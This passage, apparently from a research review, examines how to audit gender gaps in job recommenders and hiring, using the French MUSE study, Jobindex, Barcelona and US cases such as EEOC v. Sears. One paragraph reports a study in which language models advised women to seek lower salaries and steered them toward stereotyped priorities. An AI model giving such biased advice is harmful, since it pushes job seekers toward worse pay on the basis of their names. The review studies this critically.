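The recommended jobs then pay €13.40 an hour for men and €12.60 for women, a gap of 80 cents. Under the men's equation, asking for one euro less lowers the recommended wage by 60 cents, which is the explained part of the gap. The other 20 cents are unexplained. Under the women's equation, 50 cents are explained and 30 are unexplained, so the split depends on which equation the auditor uses.

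Calling part of a gap "explained" means only that it goes along with differences in the controls, which may or may not justify it. The unexplained part may reflect unfair treatment or a preference that nobody recorded.

With dozens of controls, straight-line equations may fit badly. Bied and colleagues therefore used double machine learning, which lets flexible prediction models do the adjusting:

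1. Predict the recommended job's wage from the controls, without using gender.
2. Predict from the same controls how likely the job seeker is to be a woman.
3. For each person, subtract the predictions from the actual wage and the actual gender (1 for a woman, 0 for a man). Each prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that person.
4. Fit a line through the two sets of differences. Its slope is the adjusted gender gap.

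Suppose 60% of the people with a certain profile are women, and the recommended jobs pay an average of €12.90 for the women and €13.00 for the men. The predicted wage for this profile is €12.94. With women coded as 1 and men as 0, the predicted gender is 0.6. Each woman is therefore 0.4 above the predicted gender and, on average, 4 cents below the predicted wage, while each man is 0.6 below the predicted gender and, on average, 6 cents above the predicted wage. Dividing the wage difference by the gender difference gives a slope of −10 cents in both cases, which is the gap between women and men with this profile.

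### What remained after the controls

The table compares women's top recommendations with men's. "Comparable" job seekers are those left after the researchers removed people whose gender was too easy to predict.

| Women compared with men | Everyone | Comparable people | Comparable people, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Distance from home | −0.47 km | −0.23 km | +0.40 km |
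| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Long-term contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Male-dominated occupation | −41.1 points | −21.9 points | −3.3 points |
| Fit with own search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

Holding stated preferences and qualifications constant shrinks most of the gaps between women's and men's recommended jobs but reverses the gap in distance. Women's recommended jobs are closer to home than men's overall, but farther away than those of men with the same preferences and qualifications.

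The paper reports that 17% of the pay gap is unexplained. That figure is the 0.4% gap among comparable people divided by the 2.3% gap among everyone, so it mixes two populations. Within the comparable group, the unexplained share is 0.4 / 1.6, or 25%.

The 25% unexplained share of the pay gap depends heavily on the prediction model. The researchers used random forests for their main results and describe the findings as robust to this choice. The adjusted gaps do all have the same sign. But with two other models, lasso and XGBoost, the adjusted pay gap is 0.6% and 1.0%, which would make the unexplained share 38% and 63%. For male-dominated occupations, the adjusted gap is 3.3 percentage points with random forests and 11 with XGBoost.

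The fit score in the last row of the table is the average of five yes-or-no checks on commute, occupation, wage, contract and hours, so a difference of 0.011 means about one extra unmet criterion for every 18 women. The difference is small, but respect for women's preferences can't justify it, because it measures how often MUSE fails to meet those preferences.

### People with no counterpart

The adjusted figures require common support, so the researchers trained a model to predict gender from characteristics such as occupation, education and desired wage. The model was right about 88% of the time. The researchers then dropped everyone it rated more than 95% likely to be a woman or more than 95% likely to be a man.

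This removed 124,537 people, or 35% of the total (38% of the men and 32% of the women). Many were probably looking for work in occupations dominated by one sex, since dropping them almost halved the gap in male-dominated occupations before the researchers applied any controls. Dropping them also lowered the pay gap from 2.3% to 1.6%. The 17% figure includes this reduction as if the controls had explained it.

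Dropping these people was reasonable, but the adjusted gap doesn't apply to them. Suppose 98% of the people looking for nursery work are women, and a recommender keeps sending them jobs at the worst-paid nurseries in town. There are too few men with the same profile for a comparison, so the audit would miss the problem. An auditor can still check how well the jobs match these women's own criteria, or compare the jobs' pay with that of similar vacancies nearby.

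Double machine learning also gives less weight to the remaining groups that are mostly women or mostly men. If the gap varies between profiles, each person counts in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the share of women among people with that profile. This weight is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0475 when p is 95%, so a person whose profile is 95% women counts about a fifth as much as one whose profile is evenly split. The adjusted figure therefore mostly describes people looking for jobs that both women and men want.

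### Comparison with hires and applications

Bied and colleagues also examined whether MUSE widens existing gaps between women and men, and found no evidence that it does. With the same controls, women hired in the test weeks took jobs that paid 1.0% less than men's and were 14 percentage points less likely to enter a male-dominated occupation. In MUSE's top recommendations for the same people, the gaps were 0.5% and 6 percentage points.

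This comparison is useful to an employment service deciding whether to introduce the tool. It doesn't show that the recommendations are fair, because hires also depend on recruiters, who may discriminate. Applications reflect what job seekers want more closely than hires do. In a smaller group of 12,515 people, with the same controls, women applied for jobs that paid 1.2% less than the jobs men applied for, and MUSE recommended jobs to women that paid 1.1% less than those it recommended to men.

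The results for distance show a weakness in the recorded preferences. Women in this group applied for jobs 4.3 km closer to home than men with the same controls, including the same maximum commute, but MUSE recommended them jobs 0.5 km farther away. Two people who would both accept a 45-minute commute may still dislike it to different degrees. So part of the unexplained gap in other characteristics may also reflect preferences that the form didn't capture.

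### The cost of removing gender

The researchers then tried to stop MUSE from using information that reveals gender. They trained a second model, the adversary, to predict gender from MUSE's internal representation of each job seeker and vacancy, and penalized MUSE when the adversary succeeded. *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, a 2022 Dutch paper, had applied the same idea to a recruitment dataset with 904,576 usable résumés.

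Bied and colleagues measured accuracy by how often MUSE's top 20 recommendations included the job a person got. The gaps below are for comparable people who were hired, without controls.

| | Original | Weakest penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for women | 36.6% | 36.0% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy for men | 33.3% | 33.0% | 32.0% |
| Pay gap | −1.2% | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Gap in male-dominated occupations | −23.6 points | −4.5 points | −4.7 points |
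| Gap in weekly hours | −1.9 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for women and 1.3 for men. The weakest penalty closed most of the gaps while lowering accuracy only about a third as much, and stronger penalties achieved little more. It is unclear why so mild a penalty had such a large effect, since the adversary could still predict gender correctly 85% of the time.

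This accuracy measure also favors the original version. A recommendation counts as correct only if the person was hired for that job, without having seen MUSE's suggestions. If a woman who became a receptionist would have been happy to train as an electrician, recommending the electrician's job still counts as a mistake. But the penalty applies in the same way to a stereotype and a request for part-time work, so some of the lost accuracy may come from ignoring what people asked for.

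### The case for respecting preferences

A person who can work only 20 hours a week gains nothing from a list of full-time jobs. She stated her hours before the recommender ranked anything, so an auditor of the recommender can treat them as given, following the earlier reasoning about decision points. Bied and colleagues warn that if a recommender's suggestions differ too much from people's search behavior, people may ignore them, which makes the service worse without reducing inequality.

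Later work by members of the same team supports considering stated preferences, but not relying on them alone. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments with the French service. In the first, job seekers responded better to recommendations that combined their stated preferences with their chances of being hired than to recommendations based on only one of these. In the researchers' model, the value of a vacancy is roughly the chance of getting the job multiplied by how much better off the person would be with it.

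That formula can pass on recruiters' discrimination even when a woman and a man have the same preferences. Suppose both value job A at 10 and job B at 6. Each has a 50% chance of getting job B, but recruiters for job A would hire the man 40% of the time and the woman 20% of the time. Ignoring application costs, applying for job A is worth 4 to him and 2 to her, and applying for job B is worth 3 to either. A recommender that predicts these chances correctly will show him job A and her job B, which is the best choice for each given how recruiters behave. An auditor who holds stated preferences constant will find this gap if the two state the same preferences, but will miss it if past experience with such recruiters has already led the woman to ask for jobs like B.

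### Where preferences come from

Philosophers and economists use the term **adaptive preferences** for wants that people have adjusted to what they think they can get. Bied and colleagues' 2023 paper includes a small model of how this can affect applications. A person applies if

gain from getting the job > cost of applying / expected chance of getting it

Suppose a job would be worth 300 to both a woman and a man, and applying costs each of them 50. If he thinks he has a 25% chance of getting it, applying is worthwhile if the job is worth more than 200, so he applies. If she thinks she has a 10% chance because she has heard that the firm prefers men, the job would have to be worth more than 500, so she doesn't apply, although she wants it as much as he does. The same expectation could lead her to name a lower wage or a different occupation when she registers.

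*Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (Crépon, Frot and Gaillac, 2026) shows that the lowest wage people say they would accept can change. In an experiment with 52,465 job seekers registered with the French employment service, some of those whom an algorithm had classified as pessimistic about finding work received a message that encouraged them to aim for better-paid jobs and told them what wages similar people were asking for. The message raised their lowest acceptable wage by 1.9% on average. Those who had started with a low minimum became 5.3 percentage points more likely to take a job that paid more than that original minimum.

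Women made up 67% of the pessimists and 61% of the other job seekers, so pessimism may lower women's stated wages slightly more than men's. By a rough calculation, 35% of the women and 29% of the men were pessimists. Pessimists asked for only about 2% less than the others, so pessimism probably lowers women's average stated wage by only about 0.1% relative to men's. The experiment is better evidence that a person's stated wage can change than that pessimism explains the gender gap.

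Advice can also shape what people ask for. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked four language models to advise job candidates who had the same qualifications but different names. Every model suggested a higher target salary for men. The average difference was smallest with Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest with Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. When asked to rank 25 terms of employment by priority, the models put remote work, parental leave and reduced hours higher for women, and company shares and relocation assistance higher for men. None of the candidates had mentioned children or expressed any preference.

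Born and colleagues didn't test whether people follow such advice. If they do, a woman might enter the lower salary on her registration form, and a recommender would find jobs to match. An auditor who compared her with men who asked for the same pay would find nothing wrong. In Japan, the public employment service also uses job seekers' desired wages as a reference when introducing vacancies to them, according to *Gender gap in the desired wages* (2025).

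Recommenders can influence preferences too. For *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created pairs of profiles on China's four largest job boards that were identical except for gender, with both seeking the same kind of work in the same city. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience, and their descriptions used more stereotypically female language, such as requests for patience or beauty. These gaps are small, partly because 88% of the advertisements were the same for both. The gaps existed before the profiles had been used to view or apply for any job, so the boards must have been using declared gender directly.

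The profiles then applied for the top ten jobs on their lists over several rounds, and the gap in stereotypically female language grew. Zhang and Kuhn point out that recommenders can make women and men appear to choose different jobs when they are only being shown different ones. An auditor who controls for a user's past applications may therefore be controlling for the recommender's earlier effects.

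Childcare is harder to classify because the same shortage of nursery places can contribute to both the explained and unexplained parts of the gap. One mother may ask for 20 hours because she can't find a nursery place, while another in the same position asks for 35 and hopes to find one. In the French audit, the first mother's shorter hours belong to the explained part. If MUSE recommends worse jobs to the second because of the number of children on her record, the difference belongs to the unexplained part.

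### The Sears case

US courts faced this problem long before job recommenders existed. The best-known decision is the Seventh Circuit's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Sears, Roebuck & Company* (1988). The EEOC accused Sears, a department store chain, of keeping women out of commission sales between 1973 and 1980. Commission staff sold expensive goods such as furnaces and roofing, and much of their income depended on their sales. Other sales staff earned an hourly wage selling things like clothes and cosmetics.

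The EEOC's evidence was almost entirely statistical. Women made up 61.1% of the full-time applicants the EEOC counted as interested in sales. After adjusting for six factors, including education, experience and the job applied for, its expert calculated that women should have received 37.2% of the full-time commission jobs. In many years and regions, they received significantly fewer.

Sears replied that the analysis had left out the most important control, women's interest in the work. Its managers testified that they had tried to recruit women, but that many women disliked the competition, the financial risk and the evening visits to customers. The company also presented staff surveys. The trial judge found that women were less interested and less qualified. The appeals court upheld his findings and also gave weight to the EEOC's failure to produce any woman who said Sears had turned her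 down unfairly.

The EEOC could not simply have added interest to its regression, because the application form didn't ask whether people wanted commission work. An unmeasured control of this kind can explain almost any gap. If women are a share w of the qualified pool and men are r times as likely to be interested, then

expected share of women = w / (w + r(1 − w))

According to the figures in the majority opinion, women's share of full-time commission hires rose from 9.9% in 1972 to 31.1% in 1975. If w is 37.2%, men must have been about 5.4 times as interested as women in 1972, but only 1.3 times as interested three years later. These ratios are rough because the 37.2% is an average for 1973 to 1980 and the 1972 hiring figure was an estimate. Still, it is hard to believe that women's interests changed so quickly.

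Judge Cudahy, who dissented in part, thought a change in hiring was a more likely explanation, because Sears had introduced a stricter affirmative action plan in 1974. He criticized his colleagues for barely considering how an employer shapes applicants' interests. The majority had called the question of whether interest or opportunity came first a "chicken-egg problem" and noted that the EEOC had no disappointed applicants to offer as witnesses.

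The trial judge's own findings partly support Cudahy. The judge attributed women's growing willingness to sell on commission to more part-time jobs, better access to day care, the example of successful saleswomen, and a new, less risky pay system. Sears controlled at least the number of part-time jobs and the pay system. If women turned down commission work because of how Sears paid for it, their lack of interest resulted partly from the company's decisions.

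EEOC v. Sears is a limited precedent for auditors. The EEOC was trying to prove intentional discrimination, and the Seventh Circuit decided only that the trial judge had not clearly erred, not that every analysis must control for applicants' interest in the job. A recommender's records are also better evidence than Sears had, because they show what each person asked for. Sears relied largely on managers' impressions and surveys of existing staff.

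### Different preferences, different reasons

An auditor can hold some stated preferences constant and not others. There is a strong case for holding hours and commuting limits constant, because a person may be unable to take a job that doesn't fit them. The case is weaker for occupation, since people often consider several and may not know what else they could get.

Of job seekers' stated preferences, the lowest acceptable wage has the weakest case for being held constant. A woman who would accept €13 an hour would nearly always rather have €15, so showing her the better-paid job, when she has a good chance of getting it, is fully consistent with her preferences. If a recommender shows her worse-paid jobs than it shows an equally qualified man because she named a lower minimum, holding that minimum constant would be included-variable bias.

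An audit would be more useful if it reported the gap with only qualifications held constant, then added hours and commute, then occupation, and finally the requested wage. Readers could see how much each step reduces the gap and decide which steps they accept. The French audit added preferences and qualifications together, so its figures can't show how much of the drop in the gap from 1.6% to 0.4% came from women asking for less money. The order of the steps can affect how much each one reduces the gap, so an auditor should also try other orders.

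A larger French trial may show how following job seekers' preferences affects their earnings. *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025) describes a plan to include about 500,000 job seekers and send some of them weekly recommendations. One group will receive jobs that match the search criteria they agreed on with a caseworker, and another will receive jobs chosen by a model trained on past hires. The researchers will measure applications, employment and earnings, and plan to compare the effects on women and men. A project summary from J-PAL, a poverty research center, *Recommender System in the Labor-Market*, also lists the under-ranking of women among the biases to investigate. Because the researchers assign the systems at random, they can test whether women earn more when recommendations follow their stated criteria or depart from them, without deciding which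 preferences to hold constant.

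## Which candidates should form the comparison pool?

A selection rate is the share of a candidate pool that is selected, and the auditor chooses the pool. If a recruitment agency contacts people about a nursing job, an auditor can calculate the shares of women and men contacted among everyone in the agency's database, among qualified nurses, or among applicants. Narrowing the pool is another way to hold job characteristics constant, because the remaining candidates share some of them.

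### Conditional demographic parity

**Demographic parity** means that women and men have equal selection rates. **Conditional demographic parity** means that they have equal selection rates within each stratum of a chosen variable Z:

P(selected | woman, Z = z) = P(selected | man, Z = z)

for every value z found among both women and men. Z could be occupation, years of experience or several characteristics combined. If the auditor puts everyone in a single stratum, z makes no difference and the condition is ordinary demographic parity.

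Computer scientists proposed the measure in papers from 2011 and 2013, according to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2025). The measure became known in European law through *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), in which Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell recommend it as standard statistical evidence for discrimination cases about automated systems.

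Wachter and her co-authors compare shares of women instead of selection rates. Within a stratum, women are at a disadvantage if they make up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people selected, which happens exactly when their selection rate is lower than men's. In Berkeley's department C, for example, women were 63% of the people admitted and 66% of those rejected. Women's average share across the six largest departments, weighted by number of applicants, was 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected.

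The three researchers contrast this with a test they call negative dominance, which they find implied in some European judgments. It detects a problem only if women are a majority of the people rejected and a minority of those selected. Women were only 46% of the people rejected by the six Berkeley departments, so the test would find no problem even in the raw figures, where men's admission rate was about 14 percentage points higher. The test works especially badly in male-dominated occupations. If 80 men and 20 women apply for electricians' jobs and the employer picks ten men, women are only 22% of the people rejected, although none was hired.

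For a tool that gives scores, equal averages within each stratum are not enough. Suppose every woman in a stratum scores 60, while half of the men score 40 and half score 80. The averages are the same, but an employer that shortlists everyone above 70 will shortlist half of the men and none of the women. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore measure how far scores would have to move, on average, for the two distributions to match, which is 20 points in this example.

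The conditional parity formula does not specify how to choose Z, as *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), a paper about demographic targets for AI-generated content, points out. Wachter and her co-authors leave the choice to the courts. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023) explains that under EU law, a rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage must be a necessary and proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Even an obvious candidate such as experience can be doubtful. In a worked example on invented hiring data, the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation treats years of experience as a legitimate reason for different selection rates, but warns that experience may itself reflect the biased hiring that the employer wants to correct.

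### The qualified pool

US courts usually compare the people an employer hires with those qualified for the job. A leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), which concerned race. The federal government accused a suburban school district near St. Louis of discriminating against Black teachers. Several comparisons were possible:

| Group | Black share |
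|---|---|
| Pupils in the district | about 2% |
| Teachers in the county, without the city | 5.7% |
| Teachers in the county and the city | 15.4% |
| Teachers the district hired, 1972–1974 | 3.7% |

The trial judge had compared the district's teachers with its pupils and found nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the district's teachers should be compared with qualified teachers in the relevant labor market. It noted that the general population can be a reasonable pool for a job like truck driving, which many people can do or could easily learn, but not for jobs that require special qualifications.

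This still left open which teachers were in the relevant labor market. The district had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405. If the pool included the city, the expected number was 62, more than six standard deviations higher, which chance could not plausibly explain. If the pool was the county alone, the expected number was 23, less than two standard deviations higher. The Court said that the meaning of hiring figures "obviously depends upon the figures to which they are compared", and sent the case back for the trial judge to choose the pool. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought the city plainly belonged in it, since a third of the newly hired teachers had been living there.

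The Court added that data on actual applicants would be very relevant. Justice Byron White (1977) joined the decision but, in an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, expressed reservations about its relative neglect of such data.

An applicant pool also has a weakness, because the employer can influence who applies. When Hazelwood needed to recruit teachers in the early 1960s, its staff visited mostly white colleges and did not seriously recruit at Missouri's two predominantly Black ones. If few Black teachers applied as a result, equal hiring rates among applicants would not reveal the recruiting problem. Applicants are the right pool for auditing a screener that only scores applications, but an audit of the whole recruitment process needs a wider pool.

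People who work with hiring systems also tend to favor the qualified pool. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers interviewed 40 job seekers, company representatives and employees of a recruitment agency. One participant reasoned that if five of the 25 qualified candidates in a database are women, a fifth of the people contacted should be women. Kaya and Bogers chose conditional demographic parity partly because of answers like this. They caution that women's qualifications may differ from men's for historical reasons, so judging fairness only among the qualified can itself be unfair.

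### Thin strata

A pool of 25 people is also too small to reveal much. If the agency picks five of them at random, it will contact one woman on average, but 29% of the time it will contact none. An auditor who sees a list of five men can't tell whether the agency is biased.

Strata shrink quickly as the auditor adds characteristics. A database of 180,000 CVs sorted into 87 job categories, five levels of education and ten bands of experience would have 4,350 strata, averaging 41 people each. In a category where a fifth of the candidates are women, that is about eight women per stratum. Many strata would have no women or no men, so the auditor would have to leave them out.

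Testing many strata separately also produces false alarms. If an auditor tests 20 sectors at the usual 5% threshold and the system is fair in all of them, the chance of finding at least one significant gap is still 64%, assuming the tests are independent. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* therefore recommends testing a stratum alone only if the auditor had reason to suspect it before looking at the data, and otherwise combining the strata into one figure.

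As at Berkeley, the combined figure depends on how the strata are weighted. Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting all strata equally, weighting them by number of candidates, or weighting each by the average of its share of the women and its share of the men. The third option keeps the men's occupations from dominating the result when most of the pool is men.

### A Danish recruitment agency

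Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, applied conditional demographic parity to a working system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, a recommender has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can check or skip before searching themselves. The search results hide candidates' names, photos and gender.

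The study covers 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters contacted an average of 23 people per job. Each ratio below is the rate at which women were recommended or contacted, divided by the same rate for men. If a recruiter contacted n people for a job, the tool's "top candidates" for that job are the first n people on its list.

| Candidates | Jobs | Women-to-men ratio |
|---|---|---|
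| Tool's top candidates | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the tool's list | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the list | 37,070 | 0.85 |

When recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.79 for people they contacted from it and 0.88 for people they found in their own searches afterward. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the tool together produce the fairest results.

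The pool in this main analysis is every CV online in a given month. The measure is therefore demographic parity, as the paper's definition implies, and it doesn't hold qualifications or occupation constant, so electricians and nurses are in the same pool. If Jobindex handled mostly construction vacancies, both its tool and its recruiters would contact more men even if they treated women and men in each trade alike. So the 0.70 doesn't show that the tool is biased against women who are qualified for the jobs.

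Comparing the tool and the recruiters on the same jobs is safer. On the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the list, the tool's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people contacted had a ratio of 0.85. The vacancies and the database were the same, so the recruiters contacted relatively more women than the tool alone would have. They may have corrected a bias in the tool or judged qualifications differently.

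Missing data on gender make the ratios less certain. Jobindex stopped asking for gender in 2021, so the researchers inferred it from first names where necessary. It remained unknown for 22.6% of CVs. They found the same trends when they included only people who had stated their gender.

### From the database to the candidates viewed

The study's other figures show how much the choice of pool can matter. When recruiters skipped the tool, the ratio was 0.69 for candidates who appeared on their screens and 0.81 for those they contacted. Suppose the database contains equal numbers of women and men, and recruiters view 1,000 men and contact 200 of them. The ratios then imply that they view 687 women and contact about 163, which is 24% of the women they view, compared with 20% of the men.

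So women are behind if the pool is the whole database and ahead if it is the candidates whom the recruiters viewed. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters choose more fairly when they look more carefully. But the women who appeared in the search results may also have matched the vacancies better than the men did. The recruiters' search terms and filters determined who appeared, so an auditor who uses viewed candidates as the pool leaves out any disadvantage the search caused.

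### Inside job categories

The researchers also calculated ratios within job categories, comparing the people contacted with all the CVs in the same category. They report the ten categories with the highest share of women and the ten with the highest share of men. These are some of them:

| Job category | Share of CVs | Women-to-men ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hairdressing and personal care | 63.1% women | 3.19 | 0.52 |
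| Medical secretary | 88.3% women | 2.43 | 0.44 |
| Executive management and boards | 75.3% men | 1.39 | 0.06 |
| Secretary and reception | 77.6% women | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| Nurse and midwife | 70.5% women | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| Childcare | 63.7% women | 0.73 | 0.06 |
| Electrician | 81.3% men | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Telecommunications and data | 76.2% men | 0.37 | 0.08 |

In telecommunications, women are at most about 24% of the CVs, and a ratio of 0.37 would reduce that to about 10% of the people contacted. Women were ahead in only 13 of the 87 categories, so the overall gap doesn't seem to come only from women working in fields where Jobindex has fewer vacancies. However, this count gives small categories as much weight as large ones.

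The highest ratios are the least reliable, partly because each is an average of monthly ratios. Suppose a category contains ten men, and recruiters contact 20% of the women every month. In the first month they contact one man, which gives a ratio of 20% / 10% = 2. In the second they contact three, which gives 20% / 30% = 0.67. The average ratio is 1.33, although recruiters contacted women and men at the same rate over the two months. When a category has few men, this random variation pushes the average up. The large standard errors for hairdressers and medical secretaries suggest that their monthly ratios varied widely. An auditor can reduce the problem by combining the months before calculating the ratio.

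These categories are also only a rough guide to who is qualified. An automatic classifier, built partly from job seekers' past interactions with jobs, assigned the CVs to categories. "Electrician" could include both licensed electricians and people who have done office work for an electrical firm. If a larger share of the women than of the men are in the second group, recruiters looking for licensed electricians will contact a smaller share of the women, even if they treat equally qualified people the same. The researchers did not compare candidates by detailed qualifications, which they leave for future work.

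The category ratios cover only contacted candidates and don't separate out the jobs where recruiters used the tool. They therefore can't show whether the tool does better or worse than recruiters among nurses, for example.

### When recruiters used the tool

The claim that recruiters and the tool do better together rests on comparing 0.85 with 0.81, but these ratios come from different jobs. Recruiters decided for each job whether to check the recommendations, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed. If they tended to check the list for jobs that suit more of the women in the database, the ratio would be higher for those jobs even if the list did not influence the recruiters.

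The tool's results suggest that this happened. It produced a list for every job, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 on the jobs where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 on all jobs. If each job counts equally, the ratio was about 0.68 on the jobs where recruiters didn't look. The tool works the same way in both cases, so the difference between 0.68 and 0.71 comes from the jobs and the candidates available for them.

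| | Tool's top candidates | People contacted | Contacted / tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| List skipped | 0.68 | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| List checked | 0.71 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

By this rough calculation, recruiters improved on the tool's ratio by the same proportion whether or not they had looked at its list. The mix of jobs could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent benefit of combining recruiters with the tool. The paper also gives the difference between the two ratios as 0.063, when it is actually 0.041. Jobindex could test whether the list helps by showing it to recruiters for a random selection of jobs.

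### Hiring and shortlisting in Barcelona

The main comparison in the Barcelona audit also changes more than one thing at once. Women were 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of the people hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell contrasts this near parity with women's impact ratios for shortlisting, which were 0.786 for mid-salary vacancies and 0.758 for full-time ones. For full-time jobs, the service shortlisted 9.00% of the women and 11.87% of the men. For part-time jobs, the ratio slightly favored women, at 1.03. The paper argues that an audit of overall hiring rates would have missed these disparities.

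That is true, but the comparison both switches from hiring to shortlisting and holds salary or hours constant. With no job characteristics held constant, men's shortlisting rate was still 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022. The overall rate fell from about 18% to about 9% between those years. If it was roughly midway between women's and men's rates, women's impact ratio was about 0.69 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. An auditor could have found a large gap in 2017 just by looking at shortlisting instead of hiring.

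The near parity in hiring is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two shares imply an impact ratio of 0.93. By a rough calculation, a difference of this size would be statistically significant with more than about 3,300 hires, so the records probably contained fewer. With so few hires, the true ratio could easily be below 0.9. The service also doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist to an employer.

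The salary bands do not cover all the records. The service shortlisted 11.89% of men overall, but only 9.44%, 9.45% and 8.12% of men in the three salary bands. An overall rate can't be higher than the rate in every part, so the bands must leave out some men, and the service must have shortlisted more than 11.89% of them. The ratio of 0.786 therefore describes only part of the service's work. One possible explanation is that analysts recorded salaries more often in later years, when they shortlisted a smaller share of candidates. The rates for men in full-time and part-time jobs, 11.87% and 11.74%, are much closer to the overall rate, so the records on working hours may be nearly complete.

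The number of records with known gender is also unclear. The paper reports that 24% of records lack gender, but also that there are more than 240,000 records each for women and men, which together would be nearly all of the 497,000 analyzed.

Vacancy salary is both an outcome of the matching (the €1,147 gap) and a stratum in this audit. Hours have the same problem, because the analysts who matched candidates to vacancies also determined who would be considered for full-time jobs. Galdón-Clavell argues that the full-time gap can't reflect candidates' preferences because candidates did not choose their vacancies. But analysts read the profiles before shortlisting and could have taken into account any stated preference for shorter hours.

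The results by sector come closer to comparing people in the same line of work. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies an impact ratio of 0.46. In healthcare, their share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, a ratio of 1.28. But a sector contains many occupations. The real estate and architecture pool could include both an architect and a receptionist at an architecture firm, and the auditor can't separate them without data on qualifications.

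The paper's section on causal interpretation says that this lack of data "prevents conditional parity analyses", and it does not attribute the disparities to any one part of the system. Elsewhere, though, the paper attributes the fall in women's share in male-dominated sectors to the way the service filters candidates. The share did fall during filtering, but the cause could be bias, differences in qualifications or both.

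More data would not settle every question, as the example of education shows. The service shortlisted people with higher education at rates 40% to 42% lower than high school graduates, and women were 58% to 62% of the candidates in several of the higher categories. Holding education constant might therefore narrow the gender gap. Whether education should excuse the gap depends on why more educated people did worse. They may have lacked practical training that the vacancies required, or analysts may have rejected them as overqualified for jobs they could do well.

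Even with complete records, an auditor would see only the people in the pool. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labor force, but the records contain almost none. The cause could be a failure to register them, the way analysts searched, or a rule used to prepare the data. Whatever the cause, comparing the women and men in these records cannot show how the service treats older women.

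## Should selection rates be computed for each job or pooled?

A company that sells a screening tool to many employers can calculate one impact ratio from all the applications the tool has handled, or a separate ratio for each job. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but gaps in different jobs can cancel out. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) give the example of a tool that recommends only men for doctors' jobs and only women for nurses' jobs. Its pooled selection rates could still be equal for women and men.

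Pooling can also create a gap when women and men apply for jobs with different selection rates, as happened at Berkeley. Computing a separate ratio for each job avoids both problems because everyone in each comparison applied for the same vacancy, so the employer, pay, hours and all other job characteristics are held constant.

### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

Bommasani and colleagues point out that the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule, assess adverse impact separately for each job. Federal agencies wrote the guidelines with individual employers in mind, not vendors whose tools screen applicants for hundreds of positions.

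Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies used the rule to help decide which employers to investigate. If an employer's test had no adverse impact, the agencies didn't ask for evidence that the test was valid. Courts also generally treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb, as the Supreme Court did in Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988). A ratio below 0.8 can therefore support a claim but may not be enough, and a higher ratio doesn't automatically clear the employer.

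Statistics also cover only the first of three steps in a disparate impact case. The people suing must first show that a practice screens out one group disproportionately. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the people suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the employer's needs.

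The federal government is moving away from the guidelines. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work. It argued that holding employers liable for unequal outcomes, whatever their intent, pressured them to discriminate by race. The office that sets federal hiring rules removed its references to the guidelines effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC has sent its planned rescission to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports, and the National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date.

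The Justice Department's opinion doesn't change Title VII or end claims by private parties or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The EEOC says its power to make binding rules under Title VII is limited to procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, so its guidelines on adverse impact never bound the courts. Employers may now face fewer federal investigations, but rejected applicants can still sue using the same kinds of statistics.

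### New York's pooled audits

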